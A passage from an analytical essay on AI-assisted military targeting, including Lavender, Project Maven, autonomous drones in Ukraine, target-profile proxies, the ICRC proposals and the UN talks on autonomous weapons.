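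People made the decision each time, so the drones were not autonomous weapons, but Article 36 discusses the strikes in a 2019 note on targeting people because critics objected that the categories behind them did not match the legal categories. In 2013 the lawyer Kevin Jon Heller reviewed the reported signatures and found that some described conduct that could make a person a lawful target, such as transporting weapons for an armed group. Others, such as being a man of military age in an area of terrorist activity, also described thousands of civilians. According to a 2012 article in The New York Times, some State Department officials complained that the CIA's criteria were too lax. The article gave the example of men loading fertiliser on to a truck, who might be making a bomb but might also be farmers.

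The same article reported that the Obama administration counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants, unless explicit intelligence proved after their deaths that they were not. Officials defended this by arguing that people in such places were probably up to no good. But this meant that the strikes and the count relied on the same proxy. Suppose a crew kills ten men around a truck, and four of them are farmers. The record shows ten dead combatants and no civilians, so readers cannot learn from it that the signature was wrong about four of the men.

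American records from Somalia had a similar weakness. The Intercept (2019) described an assessment in which the military classed dead people as terrorists partly for being "associated with" the armed group al-Shabaab, without explaining what counted as an association. US Africa Command tracked seven reports from the first half of 2019 that attacks had killed or wounded at least 18 civilians, according to documents obtained by The Intercept (2020). As late as February 2020, the command still acknowledged no civilian casualties in Somalia for 2019. In April 2020, it admitted that a strike near Kunyo Barrow in February 2019 had killed two civilians and injured three.

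Software can extend the method to whole populations. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe Skynet, a program the US National Security Agency used to search the phone records of about 55 million people in Pakistan for al-Qaeda couriers. The agency trained it on a handful of known couriers, using features such as travel, calling habits and changes of SIM card. One of the highest scores went to Ahmad Zaidan, the Islamabad bureau chief of the broadcaster Al Jazeera. A reporter who interviews militants has to go to the same places as their couriers and contact some of the same people, so the phone records look alike. The documents do not show whether anyone died because of a Skynet score.

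### Lavender

In April 2024 *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham into an Israeli decision-support system called Lavender. Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that the army relied heavily on Lavender in the first weeks of the war in Gaza, when the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

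According to the officers, Lavender used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave each person a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Developers trained it on data about known members, and it then searched the population for people with similar features. Abraham cites a book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, that gives examples of useful features, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses. These features may well correlate with membership in peacetime, but in a war people also change address to flee bombing, and they lend, sell and replace phones. The officers said Lavender sometimes flagged militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant.

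About two weeks into the war, officers checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender had correctly identified an affiliation with Hamas 90 per cent of the time. The army then approved its wide use. If the same error rate applied to all 37,000 people on the list, about 3,700 had no such affiliation. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. At that speed, one person could review the whole list in about 206 hours.

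The Israeli military replied that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of operatives whom the army may attack. It added that analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions. Both accounts of the review could be partly true, since orders may require an independent examination while officers under pressure spend 20 seconds on it. But the officers are anonymous and nobody outside the military has published an examination of the software, so their testimony is the only source for the figures.

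### When the label is a proxy

The training labels are a less obvious problem than the error rate. An officer who had worked with Lavender's data science team told Abraham that its developers used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. Because Hamas governed Gaza, these workers shared employers, colleagues and phone contacts with its fighters, but working for the government does not make them combatants.

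Suppose the developers of such a system label 1,000 people as militants, but 200 of them are rescue workers. The system will learn to give rescue workers high scores. A test will not reveal the mistake if its labels come from the same list, because flagging one of those rescue workers will count as correct.

A manual check can repeat the mistake if it tests only whether people are affiliated with Hamas, not whether they are lawful targets. If 90 out of 100 flagged people are affiliated with Hamas, but 15 of the 90 are rescue workers or clerks, the system is 90 per cent accurate at finding affiliates and at most 75 per cent accurate at finding lawful targets. The published figure for Lavender measures affiliation, so the share of flagged people who were lawful targets may have been lower than 90 per cent.

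Records of past strikes would make bad training labels for the same reason. The American counting rule would label the four farmers beside the truck as combatants. A system trained on those data would give higher scores to men who load trucks. Later strikes would then add more such men to the records as combatants, which would increase the apparent evidence against them.

### Project Maven in Somalia

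Maven began in 2017 as a program to detect objects in drone video and later became the wider targeting system that American forces used in Iran. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a strike near the Syrian village of Barisha in October 2019, during the American special forces raid on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that the military's observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, a farm labourer on his way home from an olive press, lost an arm, and his two friends in the vehicle died. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

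Maven correctly detected a vehicle. If Barakat's account is true, a person then wrongly inferred that the vehicle carried enemies because it was near the raid. A more accurate detector would not have prevented that mistake, and without a detector, perhaps nobody would have noticed the vehicle.

Single cases cannot show whether Maven made such harm more common. Shabibi's investigation, a joint project of The Intercept and the civilian harm monitor Airwars, therefore compares American strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived there. Maven arrived in December 2017, according to the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026). The table gives the counts reported in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) and the deaths per strike calculated from them.

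| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths comes from the greater number of strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The greater number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for about 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from one in seven (about nine of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), but with numbers this small, a gap of that size would appear by chance more than a quarter of the time even if the underlying risk had not changed.

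Maven may have contributed to the larger number of strikes, since one of its aims was to find more targets faster, but other things changed too. In March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which relaxed a rule requiring near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. The rule changed nine months before Maven arrived, so the period before Maven covers two policies. Airwars could divide its records at March 2017 to check whether strikes and deaths were already rising during those nine months. If they were, the new policy would be the more likely cause.

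A better test would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes from the same months that did not. Public information does not allow this, because the number of strikes that Maven aided remains classified (Shabibi 2026, *Maven's dawn*). According to Airwars, the first public American statement that Maven had helped to find the targets of particular strikes came in February 2024, after attacks in Iraq and Syria. The earlier comparison counts against the claim that Maven made strikes in Somalia safer, since the records contain no sign of it, but it cannot show that Maven made them more dangerous.

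Manson's book gives one reason to doubt the early software. Bot Mutiny reports that the first models detected objects with less than 30 per cent accuracy in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because the developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there.

### Killings without an operator

In the cases so far, a person approved each attack. Two incidents in Ukraine appear to be different.

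Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, told New Scientist that in 2024 his drones killed Russian soldiers with no human direction. The aviation news site AVBrief's summary of the interview, *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, quotes him as saying that "everything that will be found there in this particular area will be dead". The drones had no video feed or other link to an operator. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026, *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*) writes that ten of them attacked a field near Bakhmut and that at least two combatants died.

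The evidence is mostly Kokhanovskyy's word. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports that he was speaking at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, and a drone maker has an interest in impressing customers. He also said his company had not repeated the test. If his description is accurate, the target profile was little more than "anything found in this area", and the operators relied on the area containing only enemy soldiers. This resembles the use of the engine-heat weapon in an empty desert, except that soldiers can surrender. If a soldier had gestured to one of these drones, as the Russian soldier had done near the same city a year earlier, no person would have seen it.

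The evidence for the other incident is better, although the drones were not selecting people. On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises an investigation in which The New York Times spoke to Ukrainian officials and experts who had examined the wreckage. The drones, about six in all, carried cameras but had no antennas for contact with an operator, and none was transmitting. Their small Nvidia computers held unencrypted code, which the experts said showed what kinds of target the drones had been trained to recognise. The investigators believe that an operator programs the route to a place such as a petrol station, and that the drone then selects an object there, such as a propane tank.

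The investigators belong to one side in the war. The newspaper's article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, but its reporters saw and photographed the computers inside two similar drones. The lack of an antenna shows only that nobody was steering at the end, since a drone could also fly blindly to fixed coordinates. The code is therefore the most important evidence that the drone selected its own target.

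The three people died because the drone missed its target. It crashed into a wall, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian report on the same investigation. Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended the deaths, given that the operators chose a category of target and not a victim. That is a fair question about criminal intent, but the deaths were foreseeable however the drone chose between tanks. Even a drone that identified propane tanks perfectly might have killed the same three people, because people go to petrol stations. Whoever sent explosives to one had to consider them.

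### Evidence about a group and harm to a person

Suppose an army knows that 95 of the 100 men in a village fight for the enemy. At night a drone crew spots one of the men outside but cannot tell which, so the chance that he is a fighter is 95 per cent. Many people would hesitate to let the crew fire, but would allow it if a scout who is right 95 per cent of the time said the man was a fighter, even though the probability is the same.

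Philosophers of law have tried to explain this hesitation. In "Liability and Individualized Evidence" (1986), Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines that a taxi weaving across the road at night forces a Mrs Smith to swerve and crash. Of the ten taxis in town that night, six belonged to the company Red Cab and four to Green Cab. There is therefore a 60 per cent chance that Red Cab was to blame, and civil courts usually require only that a claim be more likely true than not. Yet it seems wrong to make Red Cab pay on that basis.

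Thomson argues that the court needs evidence with a suitable causal connection to what happened. If a witness said that the taxi looked red, the taxi's colour would explain the testimony. But Red Cab would own six taxis no matter which taxi had forced Mrs Smith off the road, so a court that relied on the number of taxis would be right only by luck. This distinction is close to the one between evidence and a mere correlate. Likewise, the share of fighters in the village would be the same if the man outside were one of the five who do not fight.

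David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher agree, in a 2012 article, that statistical evidence fails Nozick's first condition, because the court would still believe the claim if it were false. For the man in the village, this is the same as failing the restraint test. But they ask why a court should care, since it would be odd to accept more wrong verdicts merely so that judges could be said to know things. Their answer is that if courts punish people on the basis of statistics about their group, obeying the law does little to keep anyone out of prison, so people have less reason to obey it.

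The argument applies quite directly to war. Suppose an army attacks any man it sees outside the village after dark, which gives every man a 30 per cent chance of dying within a year. A man who refuses to fight is in as much danger as one who agrees. If the army instead attacks only men it sees carrying weapons to a firing position, a fighter might face a 20 per cent risk and a civilian 1 per cent. The second policy gives men an incentive to stay out of the war, which is one of the purposes of protecting civilians.

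However, incentives cannot be the full explanation. A single secret strike would hardly affect anyone's later choices, but it would still seem to wrong a civilian who died in it. Thomson's argument explains this case better because it concerns the connection between the evidence and this particular man.

One reply is that war requires less proof than a trial, because a court that lets a guilty company off does limited harm, while soldiers who hold fire may die. Someone who shoots at a driver speeding towards a checkpoint is not punishing the driver, and may act on far less than proof beyond reasonable doubt. The law of war accepts this, since it judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them. The ICRC itself says that in cases of doubt an attacker must assess whether there are sufficient indicators to warrant an attack, which does not require certainty. The reply adds that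 if bare probabilities were never enough, an army could not even shell a trench, because it infers that each man in the trench is a soldier from the fact that the others are.

The point about certainty is correct, but the trench is a poor example. A man's presence in a fighting trench is evidence about him, because being a soldier would explain why he is there. Living in a village where most men fight is much weaker evidence of that kind. So the reply shows that soldiers may act on lower probabilities than judges, but not that every source of a probability is equally good.

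The comparison with self-defence also depends on urgency. At the checkpoint, soldiers have seconds to act and no way to learn more. An army that has put a name on a list usually has time to investigate further, and Abraham's sources said it was common to attack people on Lavender's list at home at night. In such cases a high score is a reason to investigate but seldom a sufficient reason to kill, even before accounting for how rare fighters are in the population the system searches.

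### Sex, age and ethnicity

When an army selects people by features of their group, the errors fall on the civilians who share those features. Suppose a district has 5,000 men and 5,000 women, and 200 of the men are fighters. A system that ignores sex wrongly flags 3 per cent of all civilians. Its developers then add sex as a feature. Since every fighter is a man, training raises men's scores and lowers women's. The new system flags no women but wrongly flags 5 per cent of civilian men.

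| | Civilian men flagged | Civilian women flagged | All civilians flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex not used | 144 | 150 | 294 |
| Sex used | 240 | 0 | 240 |

The overall false-alarm rate has fallen from 3 to about 2.4 per cent, so the system has improved by the usual measure, but civilian men are in considerably more danger than before. This happened without anyone having to dislike men and without a technical mistake by the developers, because sex does predict who is a fighter in this district and the loss function gives no weight to how the errors are distributed. Lavender's reviewers reportedly checked that a target was male, which could not correct such a bias. That check may catch a woman flagged by mistake, but every civilian man the system flags would pass it.

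Deleting the column for sex or ethnicity from the data may not stop a system from selecting people by those traits. If an armed group recruits mainly from one minority, dialect, birthplace, surname and place of worship predict membership in the armed group, and a system can use them together in place of ethnicity. Developers could measure the false-alarm rate separately for each sex and ethnic group and limit the highest rate, as researchers do with worst-group accuracy. They would have to accept more errors overall or flag fewer fighters.

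Article 36 argues that selecting people in this way can breach the ban on adverse distinction, the rule that parties to a conflict must apply the law of war without discriminating by sex, race, religion or similar criteria. It points in particular to civilian men of military age, who may receive less protection from attack than other civilians. An army that finds only male fighters can reasonably say it is following the evidence, not discriminating, when it uses sex to rule people out. That defence is weak when being a man of 25 counts towards a decision to kill. Article 36 adds that such distinctions are especially hard to justify when they depend on characteristics people cannot easily change, unlike insignia. This fits the argument from incentives, since a man can put down a rifle or take off a uniform but cannot change his age.

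### Being killed as a pattern of data

Even if engineers solved all these problems, and a weapon attacked only lawful targets and distributed its few errors fairly, some critics would still object that it violates the dignity of the people it kills. Article 36 quotes a well-known statement of this view by the South African lawyer Christof Heyns, that people become "zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons".

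At its strongest, the objection is about what an attacker owes to each person. Killing someone is so serious that somebody should consider whether this person has to die, and should be able to decide against it. Human attackers can hold back even when the target is lawful, for example because they notice that a soldier is very young or would be easy to capture. When a target profile triggers the attack, the commander has considered only a category, and nobody has thought about the person who matches it or had the chance to spare them. The objection therefore applies even if the weapon never makes a mistake, and it is one reason Article 36 and the ICRC both want to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

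The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher and others have replied that killing people with shells and bombs respects their dignity no more than killing them because of a sensor reading. An artillery crew that fires at map coordinates knows nothing about the people in the trench, and cannot notice that one of them is 18. If dignity required somebody to consider each victim, it would rule out most weapons of the past century. Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist who opposes autonomous weapons, concluded in a 2019 review that campaigners would be unwise to rest their case on dignity alone, partly because people mean such different things by it.

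Defenders of the objection can point out that a shell kills the people in the trench because of where they are, whereas an autonomous weapon kills people because it has put them in a category. But this difference seems too slight to support the objection, since a sniper who fires at an enemy uniform also kills someone for belonging to a category, and the law of war permits it. Landmines are a more awkward comparison for critics of the objection, because they kill whoever matches a very crude profile, and many people find them worse than shells. The harm landmines do to civilians long after a war could explain that view without any appeal to dignity.

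How much of the objection remains depends on what the weapon replaces. If it replaces an artillery barrage, the people under attack lose little, because nobody would have looked at them anyway. But people targeted by a drone whose operators watch until the last moment have a chance that an operator will decide to spare them, and they lose it if the weapon replaces that drone. This chance saved the soldier near Bakhmut, and it matters even if operators seldom spare anyone.

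## Whether human control survives when the machine works on proxies

An operator who watches until the last moment can respond to a fact that nobody foresaw. A commander who releases an autonomous weapon has to allow for such facts in advance, through orders and settings that leave out some of the commander's reasons.

### One order, followed to the strike

A brigade commander wants to stop enemy tanks from reaching a bridge before friendly troops have crossed it. To do this, the planning staff assign ten drones to strike enemy tanks in a certain square between two and four in the afternoon. Engineers made the drones' target profile two years earlier from the outline of one tank model, because the enemy mostly drives that model. Each drone compares its camera image with the profile and strikes if the similarity score is above 0.90. It then logs "enemy tank destroyed", which is the engineers'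 name for a match.

That afternoon the drones destroy ten tanks, all of the right model. Six were heading for the bridge. Two were driving away from it, and one had stood abandoned in a field for a week. Allied troops had captured the tenth the day before and were driving it home. The recognition software makes no mistakes, but only six of the ten strikes do what the commander wanted, and one kills allies.

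| Step | What people or machines work with | What drops out | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Tanks that could reach the bridge in time | Nothing yet | – |
| Task | Enemy tanks in one square for two hours | The bridge | The staff, who know why the commander gave the order |
| Profile | The outline of one model of tank | Whose tank it is, and whether anyone is still fighting in it | The engineers, though they do not know where the army will use it |
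| Match | A score above 0.90 | The remaining doubt | Someone watching the video, if there is a link |
| Log | "Enemy tank destroyed" | The fact that the drone only matched an outline | Someone who inspects the wreck or asks the allies |

The staff could easily have put the bridge back into the profile, since a drone can measure which way a tank is driving. It would be much harder to add whose tank it is. The engineers knew that the profile left out ownership, and the commander's headquarters could have found out that allies were bringing back a captured tank, but nobody had both facts. The log then makes it hard to discover what the profile left out, because it repeats the words of the order.

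*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by the lawyer Aurel Sari (2026), describes a safeguard against this in NATO's targeting procedure. Headquarters staff approve a target based on a folder of intelligence, sometimes weeks before the strike. Just before the strike, whoever carries it out must make a positive identification, which means establishing with reasonable certainty that the object in front of them is the approved target and a valid military objective. In the bridge example, the drone's match replaces that check, and people disagree about whether the commander still controls the attack.

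### Nobody judges the actual target

Article 36 has argued since 2013 that people must control each individual attack. Its managing director, Richard Moyes, gave a legal reason in a 2016 paper that Sari quotes. He argued that the law addresses the people who plan or decide on an attack, so a person has to apply legal judgement to the specific military objective at the time. He called programming a machine to do this "an abrogation of human agency with respect to the law". In the example, the commander judged that enemy tanks near the bridge should be destroyed, but nobody made that judgement about the captured tank, and anyone at headquarters who had known about it would have stopped the strike.

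Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, doubts that putting a person back into the process would be enough. She has argued that people who work with fast targeting software come to see the situation in the terms it gives them, and lose the time and the habit of questioning it. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each name Lavender produces would be an example.

This position is appealing because it makes the ability to respond to something unexpected part of control. If nobody looks at the target, an unexpected fact about it cannot change anyone's mind.

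However, the argument seems to rule out every autonomous weapon, including a ship's gun that has seconds to stop a missile. The legal scholars Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti accept that conclusion because they think machines cannot exercise the discretion the law requires. Most governments and the ICRC do not accept it. Having a person look at the target also helps only if there is more to find out. A person who studied the radar track of a missile over an empty sea might learn nothing that the gun's computer lacked, but a person who looked at the captured tank for ten seconds might have seen allied soldiers sitting on it. The objection is therefore much stronger for the drones than for the gun.

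### The weapon as a tool

The United States takes nearly the opposite view. Its Law of War Manual treats the rules on attacks as obligations on persons, which a weapon cannot have. Pentagon policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have explained that this does not require manual control of each shot, because people also exercise judgement when they decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon. On this view the staff failed because they did not ask where the allies were, and nobody should have expected the drones to respond to that reason. Umbrello's example of a pilot who bombs through cloud at a target that others have checked supports the same view, since the reasons that matter in that case are the planners'.

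Commanders can respond very well to reasons when they choose where and when the drones fly. If civilian vehicles enter a square at random, at an average of one every ten hours, the chance that none enters during *t* hours is e^(−t/10). That is about 90 per cent for one hour, 55 per cent for six hours and 9 per cent for a day. A commander who cuts the drones' flight from six hours to one is responding to the reason for sparing civilians, even though the drones' software is unchanged.

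This works only if the commander knows what the profile matches, and a commander can be responsible for an attack without knowing that. A commander who releases drones without asking what else is in the square is fully to blame for what they hit but has very little control over it. "Appropriate" also sets no minimum, so an army can say it met the standard whether it gave the drones an hour or a week.

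The tool view is right that people can exercise control in advance, but that control lasts only as long as what they knew at release stays true.

### Binding the signature to the status

If control depends on how reliably the signature indicates legal status, one solution is to allow autonomous weapons only where it does so reliably. The ICRC takes this approach in its proposals for a new treaty. In August 2026 it asked governments to restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, and to prohibit those that use profiles of people to select targets.

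Such objects keep their military status longer than a requisitioned truck does, and they seldom look like civilian ones. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon that is triggered by the sound, shape and direction of travel of one type of military submarine, and so is unlikely to strike a merchant ship.

The proposed ban on profiles of people covers any weapon designed or used to be "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", which closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine. It also covers any weapon with a target profile that "otherwise represents one or more persons". This second part matters for proxies because a weapon could home in on a particular mobile phone. The phone represents its owner, even though the weapon's makers might say that it targets an object. The ban would presumably not cover a weapon that recognises tanks, even though tanks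 have crews, because the profile represents the vehicle.

The ICRC worries about the difficulty of recognising surrender, and also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would get hold of weapons that find and attack people on their own. As precedents for a ban, it points out that states banned anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines, and banned blinding laser weapons before anyone had used them in war. The ICRC thinks a ban works best before a weapon has been used. If Kokhanovskyy's account of his drones near Bakhmut is true, autonomous weapons had already been used against people by 2024.

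Armies have a serious objection to the first rule. They want autonomy largely because jamming cuts the link between a drone and its operator, and many of the vehicles they most want to stop are ordinary trucks full of ammunition. An enemy that knew about the rule could move more supplies in civilian trucks. The army could still attack these trucks with weapons aimed by a person, but it would have to forgo some lawful attacks. That loss seems acceptable where civilians drive the same trucks, which is the situation the rule is for, but it is harder to justify on a road that only the enemy uses.

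### Two tanks and a radar

The ICRC lists tanks and military radars as objects that are military by nature, but even these must pass the double test of military contribution and advantage.

A captured tank keeps its military nature when it changes sides. Destroying the one that the allies were driving home gave the commander no advantage, but the ICRC's limit would not have prevented the strike. This is a practical problem in Ukraine, where both armies use the T-72. A tank can also stop contributing to the fighting. In August 2022 Kyiv lined its main street with wrecked Russian vehicles, including tanks, and families came to look at them. A weapon that recognised tanks by their outline could have selected these wrecks as targets too.

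Whether destroying an abandoned tank offers a military advantage depends on who can get to it. If the enemy could tow it away that night and repair it, destroying it offers a real advantage. If the front has moved 50 kilometres and villagers are stripping the tank for parts, destroying it probably offers none. The tank has the same outline in both cases, so a target profile based on outline can't distinguish them. Requiring a hot engine as well would spare the tank in the village, but it would also spare the one the enemy is about to recover.

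Suppose an airport radar guides airliners and also passes warnings to the enemy's air defences. If it is a civilian model, it can become a military objective only through its use, so the ICRC's limit would bar autonomous weapons from attacking it. A commander could still order an attack after weighing the danger to airliners. But if the airport had bought a military model, the radar might count as military by nature, and a weapon that recognised the model from its pulses would attack it with no information about the airliners.

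In each of these cases the limit restricts what kind of object the weapon may attack, without regard to whose it is, whether it still matters to the fighting, or who depends on it. The ICRC also wants to restrict how long such weapons operate, over what area and how many times they strike. It wants them kept away from civilians, and it wants a supervisor to be able to switch them off wherever feasible. A supervisor who heard about the captured tank could have recalled the drones.

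### When verification ends

Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its targets are military objectives. Sari divides this duty into four elements:

- *Information gathering* means collecting facts about the possible target and its surroundings.
- *Reliability assessment* means judging how far to trust those facts.
- *Legal characterisation* means deciding whether the target counts as a military objective.
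- *Individuation* means confirming that the object the weapon is about to hit is the one that the other three elements concern.

Sari then asks who performs each element for two weapons modelled on Israeli products. One is Harpy, the loitering munition that searches for radars. The other is based on the SPICE-250, a guided bomb that recognises targets with a camera. According to its manufacturer, a pilot normally assigns a target to each SPICE-250 before release. Sari instead imagines the weapon searching an area for air-defence systems and self-propelled guns whose positions nobody knows.

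| Element | Radar hunter (Harpy) | Camera-guided weapon (based on SPICE-250) |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | The weapon detects radar signals in its area | The weapon searches the area and detects vehicles |
| Reliability assessment | It compares each signal with a stored library | It compares each image with features learned in training |
| Legal characterisation | People decide before launch that hostile air-defence radars are military objectives | People decide the same for each category of vehicle |
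| Individuation | It confirms that this signal matches and strikes at once | It classifies and ranks the vehicles, then tracks its choice until it strikes |

In both cases, people also set the required level of certainty before launch. Sari considers Harpy the more modest delegation because it confirms a target by the hostile emission that defines the category. Harpy also breaks off its attack if the radar stops transmitting, which is a real but limited response to a relevant fact. But people still have to know that the radar is hostile, since its pulses do not show who is using it.

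The camera-guided weapon relies on learned features that stand in for the legally relevant ones, so its reliability depends on how closely the two correspond. It also has to keep tracking the right vehicle between detection and strike. Sari notes that if the weapon kept adjusting its own profiles, it would start to change the legal category that people had given it.

Sari and the ICRC disagree about when verification can be complete. The ICRC wants people to assess every possible strike before activation, because it holds that only people may determine whether an attack is lawful. Sari replies that the duty to verify concerns the specific object under attack, and at activation no specific object is under attack yet. The judges in the appeal of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general who commanded the siege of Sarajevo, similarly refused to infer that attacks were lawful from the character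 of the zones where they took place. Sari argues that if verification has to cover the individual target and only people may do it, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, which the ICRC does not believe.

Sari therefore concludes that machines may perform parts of the duty, and in some circumstances all four elements. The machine would have to be capable enough, and the military benefit would have to outweigh the likely harm to civilians. Other things being equal, people must verify a target themselves where they could feasibly do so with more confidence than the machine.

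The ICRC has a reasonable answer to the point about timing. If an island has only four radars, all used by the enemy's air defences, and the commander has checked all four, then the commander has verified whatever Harpy will hit without knowing which it will find first. But such a complete list leaves the weapon very little to select, so the ICRC's standard is easiest to meet in the cases that need it least. Under the June 2026 draft of the United Nations text, which Sari quotes, a system does not count as autonomous when the people responsible determine the "specific target or group of targets".

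Sari's solution also has a gap. In the bridge example, people had classified enemy tanks as military objectives, and the drones gathered images, scored them and singled out each tank. A person or machine was assigned to each of the four elements, but the drones still killed allies. A match can complete the verification only if something else ensures that whatever matches is a lawful target, and somebody has to check, before or after activation, that this remains true.

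Sari's treatment of doubt has the same gap. Sari argues that a machine gives effect to the presumption of civilian status if it holds fire whenever its confidence is below a set level. But the drones' confidence score measures doubt about which model of tank they have detected, not about the tank's legal status.

The rule against excessive civilian harm raises a further difficulty. The harm depends on where the target is, so Sari thinks nobody can finish weighing it until the weapon has selected a target. The weapon could then send its data back to a person, which takes time and needs a radio link. It could do the weighing itself, which Sari considers beyond current systems. Or it could call off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians. The last option is the most practical, but the weapon would need a second proxy, for the presence of civilians, and would protect them only as reliably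 as that proxy indicates their presence.

### The United Nations talks

Governments have negotiated these questions in a group of experts under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Its draft, known as the rolling text, was provisional throughout.

Much of the argument was about the word "identify". In September 2025 delegates discussed a definition of identification as scanning the surroundings for potential targets and matching a person or object against a predetermined profile. This would have made it explicit that such weapons work by matching. By December the definition was gone, but the experts' draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), still described a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target". Sari finds at least five meanings of "identify" in the group's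 debates, from detecting that something is there to classifying it legally as a military objective. A government could therefore report, much as in the drones' log, that its weapon identifies enemy armour when it only matches an outline.

The July 2026 draft, as the ICRC describes it, prohibited using these weapons if their effects could not be anticipated and limited as the law requires. It called for human judgement and control, testing in realistic and variable conditions, and identification, selection and engagement functions that are adequately predictable and reliable. It also required that the weapons' operation be traceable and explainable. But it dropped the December 2025 version's restriction to objects that are military by nature and had no ban on weapons that target people, although the ICRC asked for both the restriction and the ban.

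That wording later changed. The chair introduced a revised draft when the group came to adopt its report (UN transcript, 2026), and the group adopted the report by consensus (separate UN transcript, 2026). In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a critical account of the talks, Løvold (2026) calls the September report heavily watered down and blames those two governments. Turkey stated for the record that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standards and do not require constant direct control, according to a UN transcript.

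The report then went to the treaty's Review Conference in Geneva in November. A clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. Løvold reports that Russia objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and that both had been removed by half past three on the last morning. On 21 November the conference agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The instrument's content and legal status are undecided, so for now autonomous weapons remain subject to existing law and any rules each government sets for itself.

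### American policy

The main American rules are in Pentagon Directive 3000.09. In August 2026, Sari still cited the January 2023 version. Besides appropriate human judgement, the directive requires realistic testing, including against an enemy who adapts, and weapons that stay within the time and area the commander intended. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some supervised defensive weapons are exempt from this review if they attack only objects. The directive is thus stricter about weapons that target people, but it does not ban them.

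The July 2023 edition of the Law of War Manual adds duties for the people who attack. Sari notes that they should review how accurate and reliable the information about a target is and may not attack on mere speculation.

### Rules about proxies and rules about reliability

Most of these provisions concern how dependably a weapon works. Only a few concern what its target profile may stand for.

| Provision | Status | What it does about proxies |
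|---|---|---|
| Only objects military by nature | Removed from the UN draft by July 2026 | Limits which legal facts a profile may stand for |
| No profiles of people | ICRC proposal, absent from the July draft | Rules out one whole class of proxies |
| Effects that users can anticipate and limit | July draft | Makes users ask what else fits the profile |
| Traceable and explainable operation | July draft | Could reveal a bad proxy, but does not forbid it |
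| Predictable and reliable functions | July draft | Requires reliability only |
| Realistic testing | July draft and US directive | Requires reliability, and finds bad proxies only if the tests include civilian objects |
| Appropriate human judgement | US directive | Leaves the choice of proxy to the commander |

A weapon can be entirely predictable and still rely on a poor proxy. The engine-heat weapon would pass a reliability test on a road full of buses, and its makers could explain its behaviour in one sentence. Requiring commanders to anticipate and limit the weapon's effects is more useful than requiring reliability or an explanation, because a commander could not meet that requirement on that road without finding out about the buses.

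The American manual does contain one rule about a particular proxy. As Sari notes, being a male of military age is not enough under the manual to justify an attack without further evidence. The rule governs the judgement of the people who decide on an attack. But an engineer who gave age and sex a large weight in a target profile could cause an attack on those grounds without anyone making that judgement about a particular man.
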